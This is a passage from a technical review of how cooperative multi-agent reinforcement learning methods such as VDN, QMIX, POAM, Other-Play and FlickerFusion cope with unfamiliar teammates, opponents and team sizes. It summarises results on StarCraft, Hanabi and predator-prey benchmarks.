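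Li and colleagues found that parameter sharing, a common choice in VDN and QMIX, often reduced performance, robustness and resilience in their tasks, especially where agents needed different strategies. They suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable because it depends on the assumption that every teammate behaves the same way. Across three standard benchmarks, sharing improved performance only in SMAC, the source of most of the evidence about VDN and QMIX.

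## What happens when teammates come from a different training run?

Even a skilled stranger can upset a team if it learned a different convention.

### Two landmarks

Suppose two agents must each choose the left or right landmark at the same time. The team scores 1 if they choose different landmarks and 0 if they choose the same one. Agent 1 can take the left and agent 2 the right, or the other way round, and both assignments score 1. Each training run settles on one of them, depending on what the agents happen to try early on.

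Every such team scores 1 in self-play, where agents play with the partners they trained with. Cross-play pairs agents from different runs or algorithms, such as agent 1 from one run and agent 2 from another. If both runs settled on the same assignment, the pair scores 1. If they settled on opposite assignments, both agents go to the same landmark and score 0. The average over randomly chosen runs is 0.5, no better than two agents that pick landmarks at random.

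Training gives the agents little information about the reverse assignment. Suppose each agent takes its usual landmark in 95% of the training games, independently of its partner. The reverse assignment then occurs in only one game in 400. The formula for VDN's utilities gives a Q_tot of about 0.995 for the usual assignment and −0.81 for the reverse, although both earn 1. QMIX's best fit gives the reverse assignment a value of 0.03. Unlike in Hold or Retreat, where the team learned the better of two conventions, neither convention here is better, so a newcomer cannot work out from the rules which one to expect.

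If the agents move over many steps and can see each other, an agent could watch where its partner is going and take the other landmark. An early experiment suggests that trained agents often fail to do this.

### Partners that always go to the same place

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied a game with three agents and three landmarks. They trained the agents with MADDPG, a policy-gradient method that does not use value decomposition. Each agent had its own policy network and could see the landmarks and the other two agents. The rewards encouraged the team to keep one agent near each landmark and to avoid collisions.

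In one training run, the agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of test games, and each agent tended to go to a particular landmark. The researchers then paired each trained agent with two simple partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free.

| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: how often it took this landmark with its trained partners | 74% | 25% | 1% |
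| Agent 1: team's success when only this landmark was free | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2: how often it took this landmark | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent 2: team's success when only this landmark was free | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3: how often it took this landmark | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Agent 3: team's success when only this landmark was free | 5% | 2% | 78% |

The first row for each agent covers only the games in which the original team succeeded.

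These results show that the trained agent failed to adapt. Its fixed partners always covered the other landmarks, so it only had to go to the one left. The team succeeded 65% to 78% of the time when that landmark was the trained agent's favourite, more often than the original team, but only 2% of the time when it was agent 3's least favourite. A similar pattern appeared in all five training runs.

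Matiisen and colleagues tried three changes to the training. Shuffling the order of the agents in every game worked best, because an agent could no longer assume that the partner in a particular slot of its observation would go to a particular landmark. The shuffled agents did about equally well with trained and fixed partners. When all three agents shared one network, they did much worse with each other than the original agents had, but better with fixed partners. Training several policies for each position improved results among trained agents, but they still did worse with fixed partners than with each other. Those policies had learned alongside one another, so they may have offered little practice with a partner that never gives way.

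### VDN and QMIX in mixed teams

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with teammates an agent hasn't trained with. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) mixed agents from teams trained with five algorithms: VDN, QMIX, independent Q-learning, MAPPO and IPPO. IPPO is a policy-gradient method like MAPPO, but each agent learns without information from the rest of the team. They trained five teams with each algorithm on each task. To test two teams together, they took one agent from the first and the rest from the second, then two from the first, and so on through every possible split. They ran 128 games for each split.

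The table gives average returns in three battles between Marines. The maximum is 20.

| Battle | Method | With its own team | VDN and QMIX together | With MAPPO | Average with the four other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 v. 6 | VDN | 17.2 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| | QMIX | 17.9 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| 8 v. 9 | VDN | 19.8 | 18.6 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
| | QMIX | 19.8 | 18.6 | 15.3 | 16.8 |
| 10 v. 11 | VDN | 19.9 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 18.1 |
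| | QMIX | 19.9 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 18.3 |

Weak partners cannot explain the losses with five Marines. MAPPO had the highest self-play return in that battle, 18.8, yet VDN did worse with MAPPO than with any other partner. VDN's self-play return was 17.2, but mixed teams of VDN and MAPPO agents averaged only 8.8. VDN and QMIX agents also lost about a third of their return when they played together, although they learn in similar ways.

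With five Marines, QMIX's return was lowest when about three teammates were unfamiliar, and IPPO's was lowest with two. The return recovered as newcomers replaced the rest of the team, which fits a clash between two conventions. If the newcomers were simply worse at the game, each extra one should have lowered the return further.

VDN's average return fell by 39% with five Marines, but by only 17% with eight and 9% with ten. The larger battles were also more even, since one extra enemy matters less to ten Marines than to five. A less outnumbered team can presumably win with poorer coordination, just as the stronger armies in the crash experiments coped better with a faulty unit.

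In a battle between three Stalkers and five Zealots, VDN averaged 9.9 in self-play but 13.7 with QMIX partners and 13.3 with independent learners. The 95% confidence interval for the self-play average is ±3.7, so the VDN teams probably varied widely, and some may have learned the task poorly. A more skilled partner can help a weak team even if it follows a different convention. The gap between self-play and cross-play therefore depends on the partners' skill as well as on how well their conventions match.

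Wang and colleagues also used a predator-prey game similar to Tag, in which the team earns a point whenever at least two of its three predators touch the prey at once. MAPPO predators averaged 10.6 with each other, 2.7 with QMIX partners and 1.9 with VDN partners. A version of POAM, an adaptive method described below, scored 10.3 with QMIX partners and 8.1 with VDN partners, so the QMIX and VDN predators could be useful partners.

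All these numbers come from teams that mix agents trained with different algorithms. Wang and colleagues also found that teams trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds (the number that fixes a run's random choices) learned incompatible conventions. They plotted those results but didn't list the numbers.

### VDN agents in Hanabi

Exact figures for separate runs of what is almost certainly VDN come from the card game Hanabi. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and together they try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. A player can spend a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Partners can also agree on a code in which, for example, a hint about blue cards means "play your first card".

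Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) presumably used VDN to train the Hanabi agents in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They used the open-source code for an algorithm called SAD, and the agents in the paper that introduced SAD, *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), learned with VDN. The two main changes that Hu and colleagues list concern the hardware and the shape of the network rather than the use of VDN.

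They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three seeds for each design.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

SAD agents scored close to the maximum with partners from their own training run and almost nothing with partners from other runs. In one pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as "play your second card".

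The cross-play score of 2.52 includes pairs with different network designs, which makes a mismatch more likely, so it does not apply to all VDN agents in Hanabi. An earlier published agent, which Hu and colleagues selected for its high cross-play score, averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. The extra task in the table, predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, alone raised the agents' cross-play score from 2.52 to 17.65. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards instead of on private codes.

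### Other-Play

Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi. Ordinary self-play looks for two policies, π_1 and π_2, that do well together. Other-Play looks for policies that maximize

E[ J(π_1, φ(π_2)) ]

where J is the team's expected return, φ is a randomly chosen symmetry and φ(π_2) is the second policy with its labels changed to match.

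Each agent gets its own random relabelling of the colours in every training game, so one agent's hint about red may reach its partner as a hint about blue. A code in which red means "play" and blue means "discard" therefore fails during training, and the agents have to learn to play in a way that does not depend on particular colours.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two strangers who must choose the same lever out of ten. Nine levers give a reward of 1 if the choices match, and one gives 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine, so two from separate runs match only about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest. They receive 0.9 with Other-Play partners from the same run or any other.

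This solution works only if something distinguishes the options. In the two-landmark game, swapping left and right changes nothing. If one agent's labels are swapped at random, that agent is equally likely to end up at either landmark, so every policy averages 0.5 and Other-Play gives no basis for choosing among them. A difference in starting positions would help, as would a chance to see the other agent move first.

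A convention can also stay the same under every relabelling. One of the Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", so swapping the colours does not change the code. In StarCraft, two runs might learn mirror images of one formation, and Other-Play could in principle prevent that mismatch if the map were symmetrical. It would not reconcile VDN units that charge the enemy with QMIX Zealots that hold a line in front of the Stalkers, because no relabelling turns one tactic into the other.

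Other-Play agents also did better with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. But with three players, cross-play again fell well below self-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a different type of agent.

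Most of this research compares runs of a single program that differ only in their seeds. Programs written by different people could be less compatible. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Other-Play agents for another cooperative card game, Yokai, with 22 variants of the same code. The researchers kept the 11 variants that did well enough in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, a negligible difference. The agents learned with IPPO, and Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result also holds for Q-learning, the basis of VDN and QMIX.

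Self-play does not always produce private codes. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), R2D2 and R3D2 agents both trained only in self-play. The R2D2 agents quickly got worse when paired with agents from other seeds, while the R3D2 agents did about as well in cross-play as in self-play. The paper attributes the difference to how R3D2 represents the game.

### POAM

Other-Play prepares an agent for partners that learned the same way. Wang and colleagues wanted agents that could recognize how their teammates behave and respond, whatever algorithm had trained them. Their method, POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling), works in four steps:

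1. A recurrent network, the encoder, reads an agent's own observations and actions so far and compresses them into a short list of numbers that describes the team.
2. During training, two further networks use this list to predict what the teammates observe and do. Their errors train the encoder.
3. The agent's policy receives the list along with its latest observation, so it can act differently with different teammates.
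4. A value network, which estimates future reward, also receives the list. It learns from the experience of all the agents on the team, while the policy learns only from the agents that POAM controls.

After training, each POAM agent needs only the encoder and the policy, so it can still act on its own observations. In each training game, POAM agents share the team with agents from five fixed teams, each trained with a different algorithm. The number of POAM agents varies, but every team includes at least one POAM agent and at least one agent from the fixed teams.

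Wang and colleagues use a small game to show why it helps to train several newcomers together. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one agent chooses 1. Two of the agents are newcomers, and the third is an unfamiliar teammate that chooses 1 a third of the time. If the newcomers choose independently, each with the same probability of choosing 1, they can win at most 4/9 of the games. If one newcomer always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win whenever the unfamiliar teammate chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. The newcomers therefore need a convention between themselves as well as a way to fit in with unfamiliar teammates.

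When playing with teams from its training, POAM achieved higher final returns than all the baselines in the predator-prey game and in the five-Marine and three-Stalker battles. In the two larger Marine battles, IPPO agents trained with the same mixture of teammates did about as well. POAM's predictions also improved during a game as it saw more of its teammates, which suggests that the encoder worked as intended.

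POAM and IPPO both earned lower returns with unseen teammates from new seeds. POAM still did significantly better than IPPO on three of the five tasks and slightly better on the other two. It also generally did better than IPPO after training only with MAPPO, QMIX and independent learners and then playing with VDN and IPPO agents. The encoder therefore helps with unfamiliar teammates, but POAM still does better with familiar ones.

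The version of POAM trained with only one newcomer per team helped much more on teams of three Stalkers than on teams of five Marines. With Stalkers, it averaged 19.4 alongside VDN partners and 19.3 alongside QMIX partners, close to a perfect result. With Marines, it averaged only 11.5 and 12.0, about the same as VDN and QMIX agents teamed with each other.

POAM is a policy-gradient method. In these tests, its agents had to work with fixed VDN and QMIX teammates, and it does not make VDN or QMIX agents more adaptable. All POAM agents share one network, which Wang and colleagues warn may work poorly where agents need very different roles.

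### Teammates that are strangers to each other

In *PACT*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by building each team from the agents under test and two other groups that had never played together. They also gave the groups different rewards during training. Some StarCraft groups earned more for damage and kills and lost reward for keeping their distance. Others lost reward when allied units suffered and gained it for staying further from the enemy. The teammates therefore differed in how much risk they took, as well as in the convention they had happened to learn.

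PACT adds two parts to POAM's approach. One trains the agent to form similar descriptions of teammates that share a reward scheme and different descriptions of teammates that don't. The other is a network that models how the agents on the team affect one another. In the table, VDN and QMIX trained only in self-play, while POAM and PACT trained with mixed groups. All the test groups had reward schemes that were absent from POAM's and PACT's training.

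| Task | VDN | QMIX | POAM | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey (return) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| 3 Stalkers v. 4 Zealots (win rate) | 3.1% | 3.3% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| 5 Marines v. 6 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| 8 Marines v. 9 | 45.6% | 45.9% | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| 10 Marines v. 11 | 50.9% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 66.8% |

The low scores for VDN and QMIX in the first two tasks are partly due to the test setup. Each team there has three agents, and at least two are always unfamiliar, so a single VDN or QMIX agent plays with two partners that weren't trained together either. But PACT did much better in the same position, so part of the loss was avoidable. The comparison is only approximate, because Zhang and colleagues tested each self-play agent with groups that other algorithms had trained.

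As in Wang and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar teammates did less harm in the larger battles. With ten Marines, QMIX did better than POAM despite having trained only with its own team, and PACT's lead over QMIX was well within the margin of error. PACT's average gain of 21.0% over the best alternative is also relative. With five Marines, the win rate rose from 8.3% (for IPPO trained with mixed groups) to 10.8%, so the best method still lost about nine battles in ten.

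In one test in *PACT*, Zhang and colleagues measured how differently two StarCraft groups behaved, using nine statistics that included how far apart allied units stood, how close they came to the enemy and how often they concentrated their fire. Larger differences generally made cooperation harder, especially for POAM and IPPO. Because the measure combines all nine statistics, it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from spacing alone.

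## What happens when opponents or team sizes change?

A team whose members are all familiar and working properly can still fail if the opponents play differently or there are more units than before.

### An enemy with one order

Standard SMAC battles give agents little practice with varied opponents. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduced a lightweight version of SMAC, describes a test of the StarCraft AI that supposedly controls the enemy. The test ran three battles at various difficulty levels, using the same random seed and allied units that acted at random. The rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places, so the paper concludes that the AI almost certainly gives the enemy units no orders. Each map file contains a single, unchanging order to attack towards a particular point, usually where the allied units start.

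Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *SMAC-Hard* that agents can exploit this. Enemy units sometimes reach the point and get stuck there because no allied unit is close enough to draw them away, so a team can hide at first and then kill them one at a time. According to the paper, many trained teams win this way when three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. This learned team formation works only because of a flaw in the enemy's script.

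### Two rules for choosing a target

Deng and colleagues then tested two targeting rules for the enemy in a battle between ten Marines and eleven. One rule was to attack the nearest Marine, and the other was to attack the Marine with the least health. QMIX and MAPPO both learned to win almost every battle against either rule within two million steps. When the enemy chose between the two rules at random, QMIX won 36.9% of battles and MAPPO won 39.4%.

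Recordings of the battles suggest why the mixture is difficult. If the enemy attacks the nearest Marine, a badly hurt Marine should drop back so that healthier ones take the fire. If the enemy attacks the weakest Marine, the hurt one should move forward and draw fire while its teammates shoot. A Marine facing the mixture has to work out which rule the enemy is using before it can tell which way to move.

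The low win rates show that one policy is harder to learn for two opponents than for one. They don't show a failure with unfamiliar opponents, because both rules occurred in training. Too little training may be part of the difficulty. In a later experiment with a different mixture of opponents, QMIX's win rate in the same battle rose from 36.5% after two million steps to 68.1% after ten million.

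### Opponents kept out of training

SMAC-HARD, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues, replaces the enemy's single order with several scripts and picks one at random. To write the scripts, a large language model planned a strategy for each side, turned both plans into code, and suggested changes based on the simulated battles. The researchers kept an enemy script once the two sides' win rates had settled.

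Deng and colleagues trained some teams against the mixture of scripts for ten million steps. They trained others for just as long against SMAC's usual opponent and introduced the new scripts only in testing, which they call a black-box evaluation. Comparing the two groups helps show whether a team loses because the new opponents are harder to beat or because its tactics don't work against them. If only the teams trained against the mixture win, the new opponents are beatable, and the other teams lost because they had learned the wrong response.

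The table gives win rates for QMIX. Deng and colleagues did not test VDN. The teams in the first column of results trained for only two million steps, so their win rates understate what longer training would achieve.

| Battle | Usual opponent in training and testing | Mixture in training and testing | Usual opponent in training, mixture in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines v. 3 | 98.0% | 99.4% | 1.2% |
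| 8 Marines v. 8 | 98.0% | 96.3% | 3.8% |
| 10 Marines v. 11 | 95.2% | 68.1% | 0% |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots v. the same | 97.3% | 41.3% | 5.1% |
| 2 Marines v. 1 Zealot | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 Stalkers v. 3 Zealots | 99.4% | 99.1% | 33.6% |
| 3 Stalkers v. 4 Zealots | 98.6% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| 3 Stalkers v. 5 Zealots | 77.7% | 34.4% | 53.1% |

The battles with equal numbers of Marines are the clearest evidence that a learned tactic failed against new opponents. With eight Marines, QMIX could learn to beat the new scripts almost every time, but teams that had trained against the usual opponent won fewer than 4% of these battles. A harder task therefore cannot explain the gap of more than 90 percentage points.

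Two Marines against one Zealot is the opposite case. Under the usual script, the Zealot turns towards whichever Marine is shooting, so the Marines can take turns attacking and keep it running between them. Under the new script, it chases one Marine throughout. That Marine has to keep retreating while the other shoots, and a few mistakes are enough to lose. None of the five algorithms Deng and colleagues tried ever won this battle, even after training against the new scripts. The old tactic no longer works, but the task is also much harder, so the 0% win rate doesn't show how much each contributed to the failure.

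In the battles between Stalkers and Zealots, some tactics carried over. A Stalker can beat a Zealot by kiting, which means shooting, stepping back and shooting again. Deng and colleagues suggest that three Stalkers can defeat three ordinary Zealots just by attacking, but must learn strict kiting to defeat four or five. Kiting depends on where the Zealots are, so it should still work when they choose their targets differently. QMIX's results partly support this. Its win rate against the new scripts rose from 33.6% with three Zealots to 74.6% with four, but fell to 53.1% with five. The win rate of HAPPO, a policy-gradient method, fell from 37.2% with three Zealots to 0% with four and with five.

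QMIX also did better against five Zealots after training with the usual opponent than after training with the mixture. More varied training therefore does not always help when the number of training steps is fixed. A team may do better by mastering one tactic that works in many situations than by partly learning several responses.

All four algorithms in the black-box test scored exactly 0% in 12 of the 23 battles. Every algorithm may have learned to exploit the same flaws. The software could also explain the scores, because SMAC-HARD replaces the enemy's controls and changes how the game processes each side's actions. Deng and colleagues don't report testing the same teams in the new software against a copy of the usual opponent, which would have shown whether the software was the cause. The teams did better with Stalkers, which makes a general software fault less likely.

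### Remembering the second-best plan

The mixture also tests how well a method learns in the first place. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) used three SMAC-HARD battles to test S2Q, a method that keeps track of several good joint actions instead of one.

A two-agent game illustrates the idea. Each agent chooses A, B or C, and the team earns 8 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 6 if both choose C. After training, the researchers swap the rewards for A and C and continue training. QMIX doesn't find the best joint action before or after the change. Weighted QMIX finds it before the change but doesn't switch afterwards, while S2Q switches to C.

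Like Weighted QMIX, S2Q trains an estimate of the team's value, Q*, that has no monotonicity constraint. It also trains several monotonic estimates. The first learns which joint action is best. The next uses targets that give that action an artificially low value, so it learns the second-best joint action, and so on. During training, S2Q chooses among these candidate actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q*/T), where T controls how often it tries the lower-ranked ones. If three candidates have Q* values of 8, 7 and 6 and T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The agents communicate during training so that they all follow the same candidate.

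This lets the team regularly try complete alternatives, which agents exploring independently rarely do. In six difficult battles against SMAC's usual opponent, S2Q had an average win rate of 73.4%, compared with 43.9% for QMIX. Jo and colleagues report that S2Q also outperformed every other method they tried against the mixed opponents in SMAC-HARD, and that adding it to VDN improved VDN's results.

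S2Q adapts to changes during training. In its standard form, the agents use only the estimate for the best joint action once training ends, so they cannot switch to a stored alternative when a new opponent appears. The tests with mixed opponents measure how well a team copes with randomness in training. A team with a better policy for many opponents may also do better against one it has never met, but this needs a separate test.

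### Sixty-three ways to play

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) creates a range of opponents by combining settings for the enemy's behaviour in SMAX, a version of SMAC written to run quickly on graphics processors. The enemy may or may not shoot. It can move towards the centre, towards the allied units or at random. Two other settings control how it picks targets and whom it attacks (the closest unit, the weakest or a random one), and another controls its persistence. If the enemy shoots, these settings give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. If it doesn't, the attack and persistence settings have no effect, which leaves 9. Each of the 63 strategies can start at one of three distances from the allied team, giving 189 configurations.

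QMIX and MAPPO teams trained against SMAX's usual opponent won almost every battle against it, but their performance collapsed against opponents with modified strategies. Because MAPPO does not factorise the team's value, its collapse suggests that this kind of failure can happen without value decomposition.

Kim and colleagues then trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 configurations and tested them on other configurations. They used five battles, two of which they made harder by adding enemies, and trained eight teams per battle for ten million steps each. The table gives average win rates. LEICA is their proposed remedy.

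| Configurations in training | Method | Familiar configurations | Unfamiliar configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | QMIX | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| | MAPPO | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| | LEICA | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | QMIX | 58.3% | 16.8% |
| | MAPPO | 53.7% | 19.7% |
| | LEICA | 76.1% | 55.1% |
| 30 | QMIX | 52.2% | 23.4% |
| | MAPPO | 53.5% | 17.2% |
| | LEICA | 63.5% | 33.9% |

With three training configurations, QMIX did almost as well against unfamiliar opponents as against familiar ones. But the test was also milder, because every army started at the middle distance and two of the three unfamiliar configurations differed from a training configuration in only one setting. So the result doesn't show that less variety makes teams more robust.

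The result with 30 configurations is harder to dismiss because seven of the ten unfamiliar configurations differed from one of the training configurations in only one setting, yet QMIX won less than half as often against the unfamiliar group. Training on many opponents does not ensure that a team can handle a new combination of familiar behaviours.

However, the unfamiliar opponents may have been stronger. Nine of the ten were persistent attackers, compared with 13 of the 30 in training, and five of the training opponents did not shoot at all. The experiment with ten training configurations has a similar imbalance. Training a QMIX team on the unfamiliar group would show how much of the gap comes from the opponents' strength, but Kim and colleagues did not do this.

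After training on ten configurations, LEICA teams beat the unfamiliar opponents 55.1% of the time, so those opponents were beatable far more often than QMIX's 16.8% win rate suggests. Some of LEICA's lead comes from playing better in general, since it also won more often than QMIX against familiar opponents, but its lead was about 18 percentage points against familiar opponents and about 38 against unfamiliar ones.

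A change of opponent can also make a task easier. When Kim and colleagues replaced 40% of the enemy's actions with random ones, MAPPO won more than 93% of battles against both familiar and unfamiliar configurations. In Tag, a better-trained prey made only a small difference, as MAPPO predators averaged 162.7 against prey trained with MAPPO and 159.2 against prey trained with LEICA.

Disruptions can also compound each other. After training on ten configurations, MAPPO won 53.7% of battles against familiar opponents and 19.7% against unfamiliar ones. When Kim and colleagues replaced 20% of the allied units' actions with random ones, the win rate fell to 39.6% against familiar opponents and 2.7% against unfamiliar ones. Occasional mistakes that a team can tolerate against familiar opponents may therefore make it lose almost every battle against unfamiliar ones.

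### Rewarding moves that change the enemy's response

LEICA starts from the idea that a team can influence what the enemy does next, even though it cannot choose the enemy's strategy. If a Marine steps forward, some enemies may turn to chase it a moment later, though their positions don't change immediately.

The method extends MAPPO in five steps:

1. It divides the state into numbers that the team's actions change directly, such as the allied units' positions and the enemies' health, and numbers that mainly depend on the opponent, such as the enemies' positions.
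2. Each agent has a recurrent network that compresses its history into two short descriptions, one for predicting each part of the state.
3. A prediction network estimates the opponent's part of the next state. Its derivatives show which of the directly controlled numbers most affect the enemy's response.
4. The method gives each directly controlled number a weight that depends on this influence and on how much the number matters to the team's estimated future reward. Influence counts for more early in training, and the effect on reward counts for more later.
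5. Each agent earns a small extra reward if its action changes the heavily weighted numbers more than its usual choice of actions would.

The predictions and weights are needed only in training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history, including a learned description of the battle so far.

Recognizing the opponent accounted for only part of LEICA's benefit. With ten training configurations, a version of LEICA without the extra reward won 28.1% of battles against unfamiliar opponents, compared with 19.7% for MAPPO and about 55% for the full method. Rewarding influence isn't enough either. LAIES, an earlier method that Kim and colleagues rebuilt on top of QMIX, rewards influence differently and did worse than plain QMIX against unfamiliar opponents in all three experiments.

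LEICA has not been shown to help VDN or QMIX, since Kim and colleagues built it only on MAPPO and did not test VDN. Even with LEICA, teams trained on 30 configurations lost about two-thirds of their battles against unfamiliar opponents.

### Why an extra agent does not fit

If an agent's network has a fixed number of inputs, the inputs that described an opponent can also describe its replacement, but there are no inputs left for an extra unit.

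The SMAC battles that Jo and colleagues list show the problem. In a battle between five Marines and six, each agent's observation contains 55 numbers and the agent chooses among 12 actions. With 27 Marines against 30, these rise to 285 numbers and 36 actions. Each extra Marine on either side adds five numbers to the observation, and each extra enemy also adds an action, because attacking each enemy is a separate action.

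A network designed for five Marines against six has no weights for the inputs that describe an additional Marine. If each Marine is described by five numbers and the first layer has 64 units, another Marine requires 5 × 64 = 320 new weights. Setting them to zero makes the agents ignore the newcomer, while setting them at random adds noise to every utility. Neither choice uses what the network has learned about other Marines. The usual labels that tell agents apart also have no entry for the newcomer.

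QMIX's mixing network also has a fixed number of inputs, but this is no obstacle after training, when only the individual agents' networks matter.

### Attention over entities

One solution is to treat the observation as a list of entities, such as teammates, opponents and obstacles, and process each with the same weights. A small network turns the features and type of each entity into a token, which is a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then combines the tokens. For each entity j, it computes a score z_j for how relevant that entity is to the agent, and a list of numbers v_j that describes it. The combined description is

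w_1 v_1 + … + w_m v_m, where w_j = exp(z_j) / [ exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m) ]

The same weights work for any number of entities, m. A fifth predator passes through the same network as the first four, so the agent can use what it has learned about predators. *FlickerFusion* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2024) starts from two versions of QMIX, one with this design and one with an ordinary network that has a fixed number of inputs.

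A network that can accept more entities won't necessarily behave sensibly with them. The weights w_j always add up to 1, so extra entities reduce the share of those already there. Suppose one nearby predator has a score of 2 and three other entities have scores of 0. The predator gets e² / (e² + 3) = 71% of the weight. With seven entities scoring 0 instead of three, it gets only 51%, although it is just as dangerous. The later layers of the network then receive a combination unlike those in training. Koh and colleagues make the general point that the network never learned to handle lists longer than those it trained on.

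Attention also gives two blockers and a pursuer no practice at dividing the work among four.

### Predators that arrive halfway through

Most research on changing team sizes sets the number of agents and other entities at the start of each episode. Koh and colleagues studied what happens when some arrive partway through. They note that units can leave a standard SMAC battle but never join one.

In this version of Tag, the learning agents are prey that must avoid being caught. They trained in games with one to four prey and one to four predators. In one test, each episode began with one prey and one predator, and one to three more entities joined later. When a second prey arrives, the two can run in different directions to divide the predators' attention. When a second predator arrives, a prey may have to abandon its escape route at once.

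Existing methods did worse when entities arrived partway through, even though the total stayed within the range they had trained on. Agents that had learned to deal with four predators from the start were evidently unprepared for a group that grew during the chase. Their tactic may have stopped working, since a new predator can make a sensible route dangerous. The task itself may also have been harder, because a predator that appears on the far side of a fleeing prey may be difficult for any agent to avoid.

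Koh and colleagues also tested larger groups than the agents had trained with. They call a test out of domain if it always includes more of at least one type of entity than training ever did. For example, if training had at most four predators, a test with five or more would be out of domain. In an example with QMIX and attention, the agents' reward fell sharply at both out-of-domain levels tested, and their results became much less consistent.

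Lower rewards in these tests are weak evidence that the formation failed. Five predators can catch prey more easily than four, so the reward would probably fall even if the prey played perfectly. A prey team trained against five predators would be a better comparison. Without one, if another method does better on the same test, that can at least show that some of the loss was avoidable.

### Hiding some of the entities

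The remedy that Koh and colleagues propose, FlickerFusion, keeps the number of entities within the familiar range by hiding some of them. For each type of entity, every agent ignores

max(0, number present − largest number in training)

of them at each step. Suppose the agents trained with up to four predators and now face six. Each agent ignores two predators, chosen at random and independently of the other agents. At the next step, it makes a new random choice. During training, agents also have entities hidden from them, so that they learn to act with incomplete observations.

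A given predator is hidden from a given agent with probability 2/6 = 1/3, and stays hidden for three steps in a row with probability 1/27, or about 4%. An agent with memory can therefore combine its recent observations into a nearly complete picture. The name comes from an effect in human vision, where a light that flickers quickly enough appears steady.

Independent choices also spread the gaps across the team. Suppose N entities of one type are present, each of n agents ignores Δ of them, and d(i) agents ignore entity i. On average, the share of agents that ignore a given entity is Δ/N. Koh and colleagues prove that the expected total distance from this share, added up over all N entities, is at most

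√( Δ(N − Δ) / n )

With four agents and six predators, two of them ignored, the limit is √2 ≈ 1.41, an average of 0.24 per predator. With 16 agents, the average falls to 0.12. A larger team is therefore less likely to leave one predator unnoticed by most of its members.

FlickerFusion can be added to a network with or without attention and needs no extra weights when more entities appear. Koh and colleagues created 12 tests with changing numbers of entities and report that FlickerFusion achieved higher rewards than existing methods and more consistent results than QMIX, which it builds on. Every method was tested on the same tasks, so at least part of the existing methods' drop in performance was not due to harder tasks.

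The method makes a new situation resemble a familiar one, which helps only if the familiar response still works. Prey that can escape four predators by spreading out may benefit from treating six predators as four. If six predators can surround the whole arena, the prey need a different tactic, and hiding two predators at a time does not help them learn it. Koh and colleagues also assume that every agent can see all the entities. In SMAC, where agents already miss distant units, hiding more of them could do more harm.

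### Teams with different abilities

The abilities of a team's members can also change while its size stays the same. In one set of SMACv2 battles described by Jo and colleagues, each of five units has a 45% chance of being a Marine, a 45% chance of being a Marauder and a 10% chance of being a Medivac, which heals other units.

This prevents a team from relying on a single division of labour, but Kim and colleagues note that SMACv2 draws its test battles from the same distribution as its training battles. If units are drawn independently, three or more of the five are Medivacs in fewer than 1% of battles, so the average win rate depends very little on how the agents handle such a team. VDN's weak SMACv2 results in the QFIX tests therefore mainly show that VDN had trouble learning one policy for many kinds of team. They do not show what happens when a team that has mastered one composition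 is suddenly given another.

Kim and colleagues came closer to testing a change in abilities. They used simulated robots in which different agents controlled different body parts. They trained the agents with motors between 90% and 110% of normal strength and tested them at 85%, 100% and 115%. LEICA did better than MAPPO in both training and test conditions. But the tests also changed the wind and the target speed, so the results do not isolate the effect of motor strength.

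## Is value decomposition the cause of the fragility?

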